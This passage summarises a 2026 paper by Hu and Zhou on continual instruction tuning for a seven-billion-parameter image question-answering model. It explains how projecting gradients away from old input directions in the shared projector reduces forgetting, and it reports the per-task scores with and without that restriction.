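*Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (Hu and Zhou, 2026) applies the data-based restriction to a model with seven billion parameters that answers questions about images. All tasks share a small network, called the projector, that converts image features into vectors the language model can process. After each task, the method updates the average of *xxᵀ* over all the inputs *x* that each layer of this network has received. It then finds the leading directions of this matrix that account for 99 per cent of the sum of its singular values, and removes them from later gradients. The restriction is approximate because old inputs still have a small component in the remaining directions.

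After learning eight tasks in sequence, the model had an average score of 67.5 with the restriction and 64.9 without it. Most of the difference came from earlier tasks. The score for ImageNet, the third task, was 94.2 with the restriction and 83.6 without it, and the score for TextVQA, the second, was 59.6 compared with 55.8. On the last two tasks, the restricted model scored 0.9 and 0.3 points lower, as one would expect if protecting old inputs leaves a little less room for new ones.
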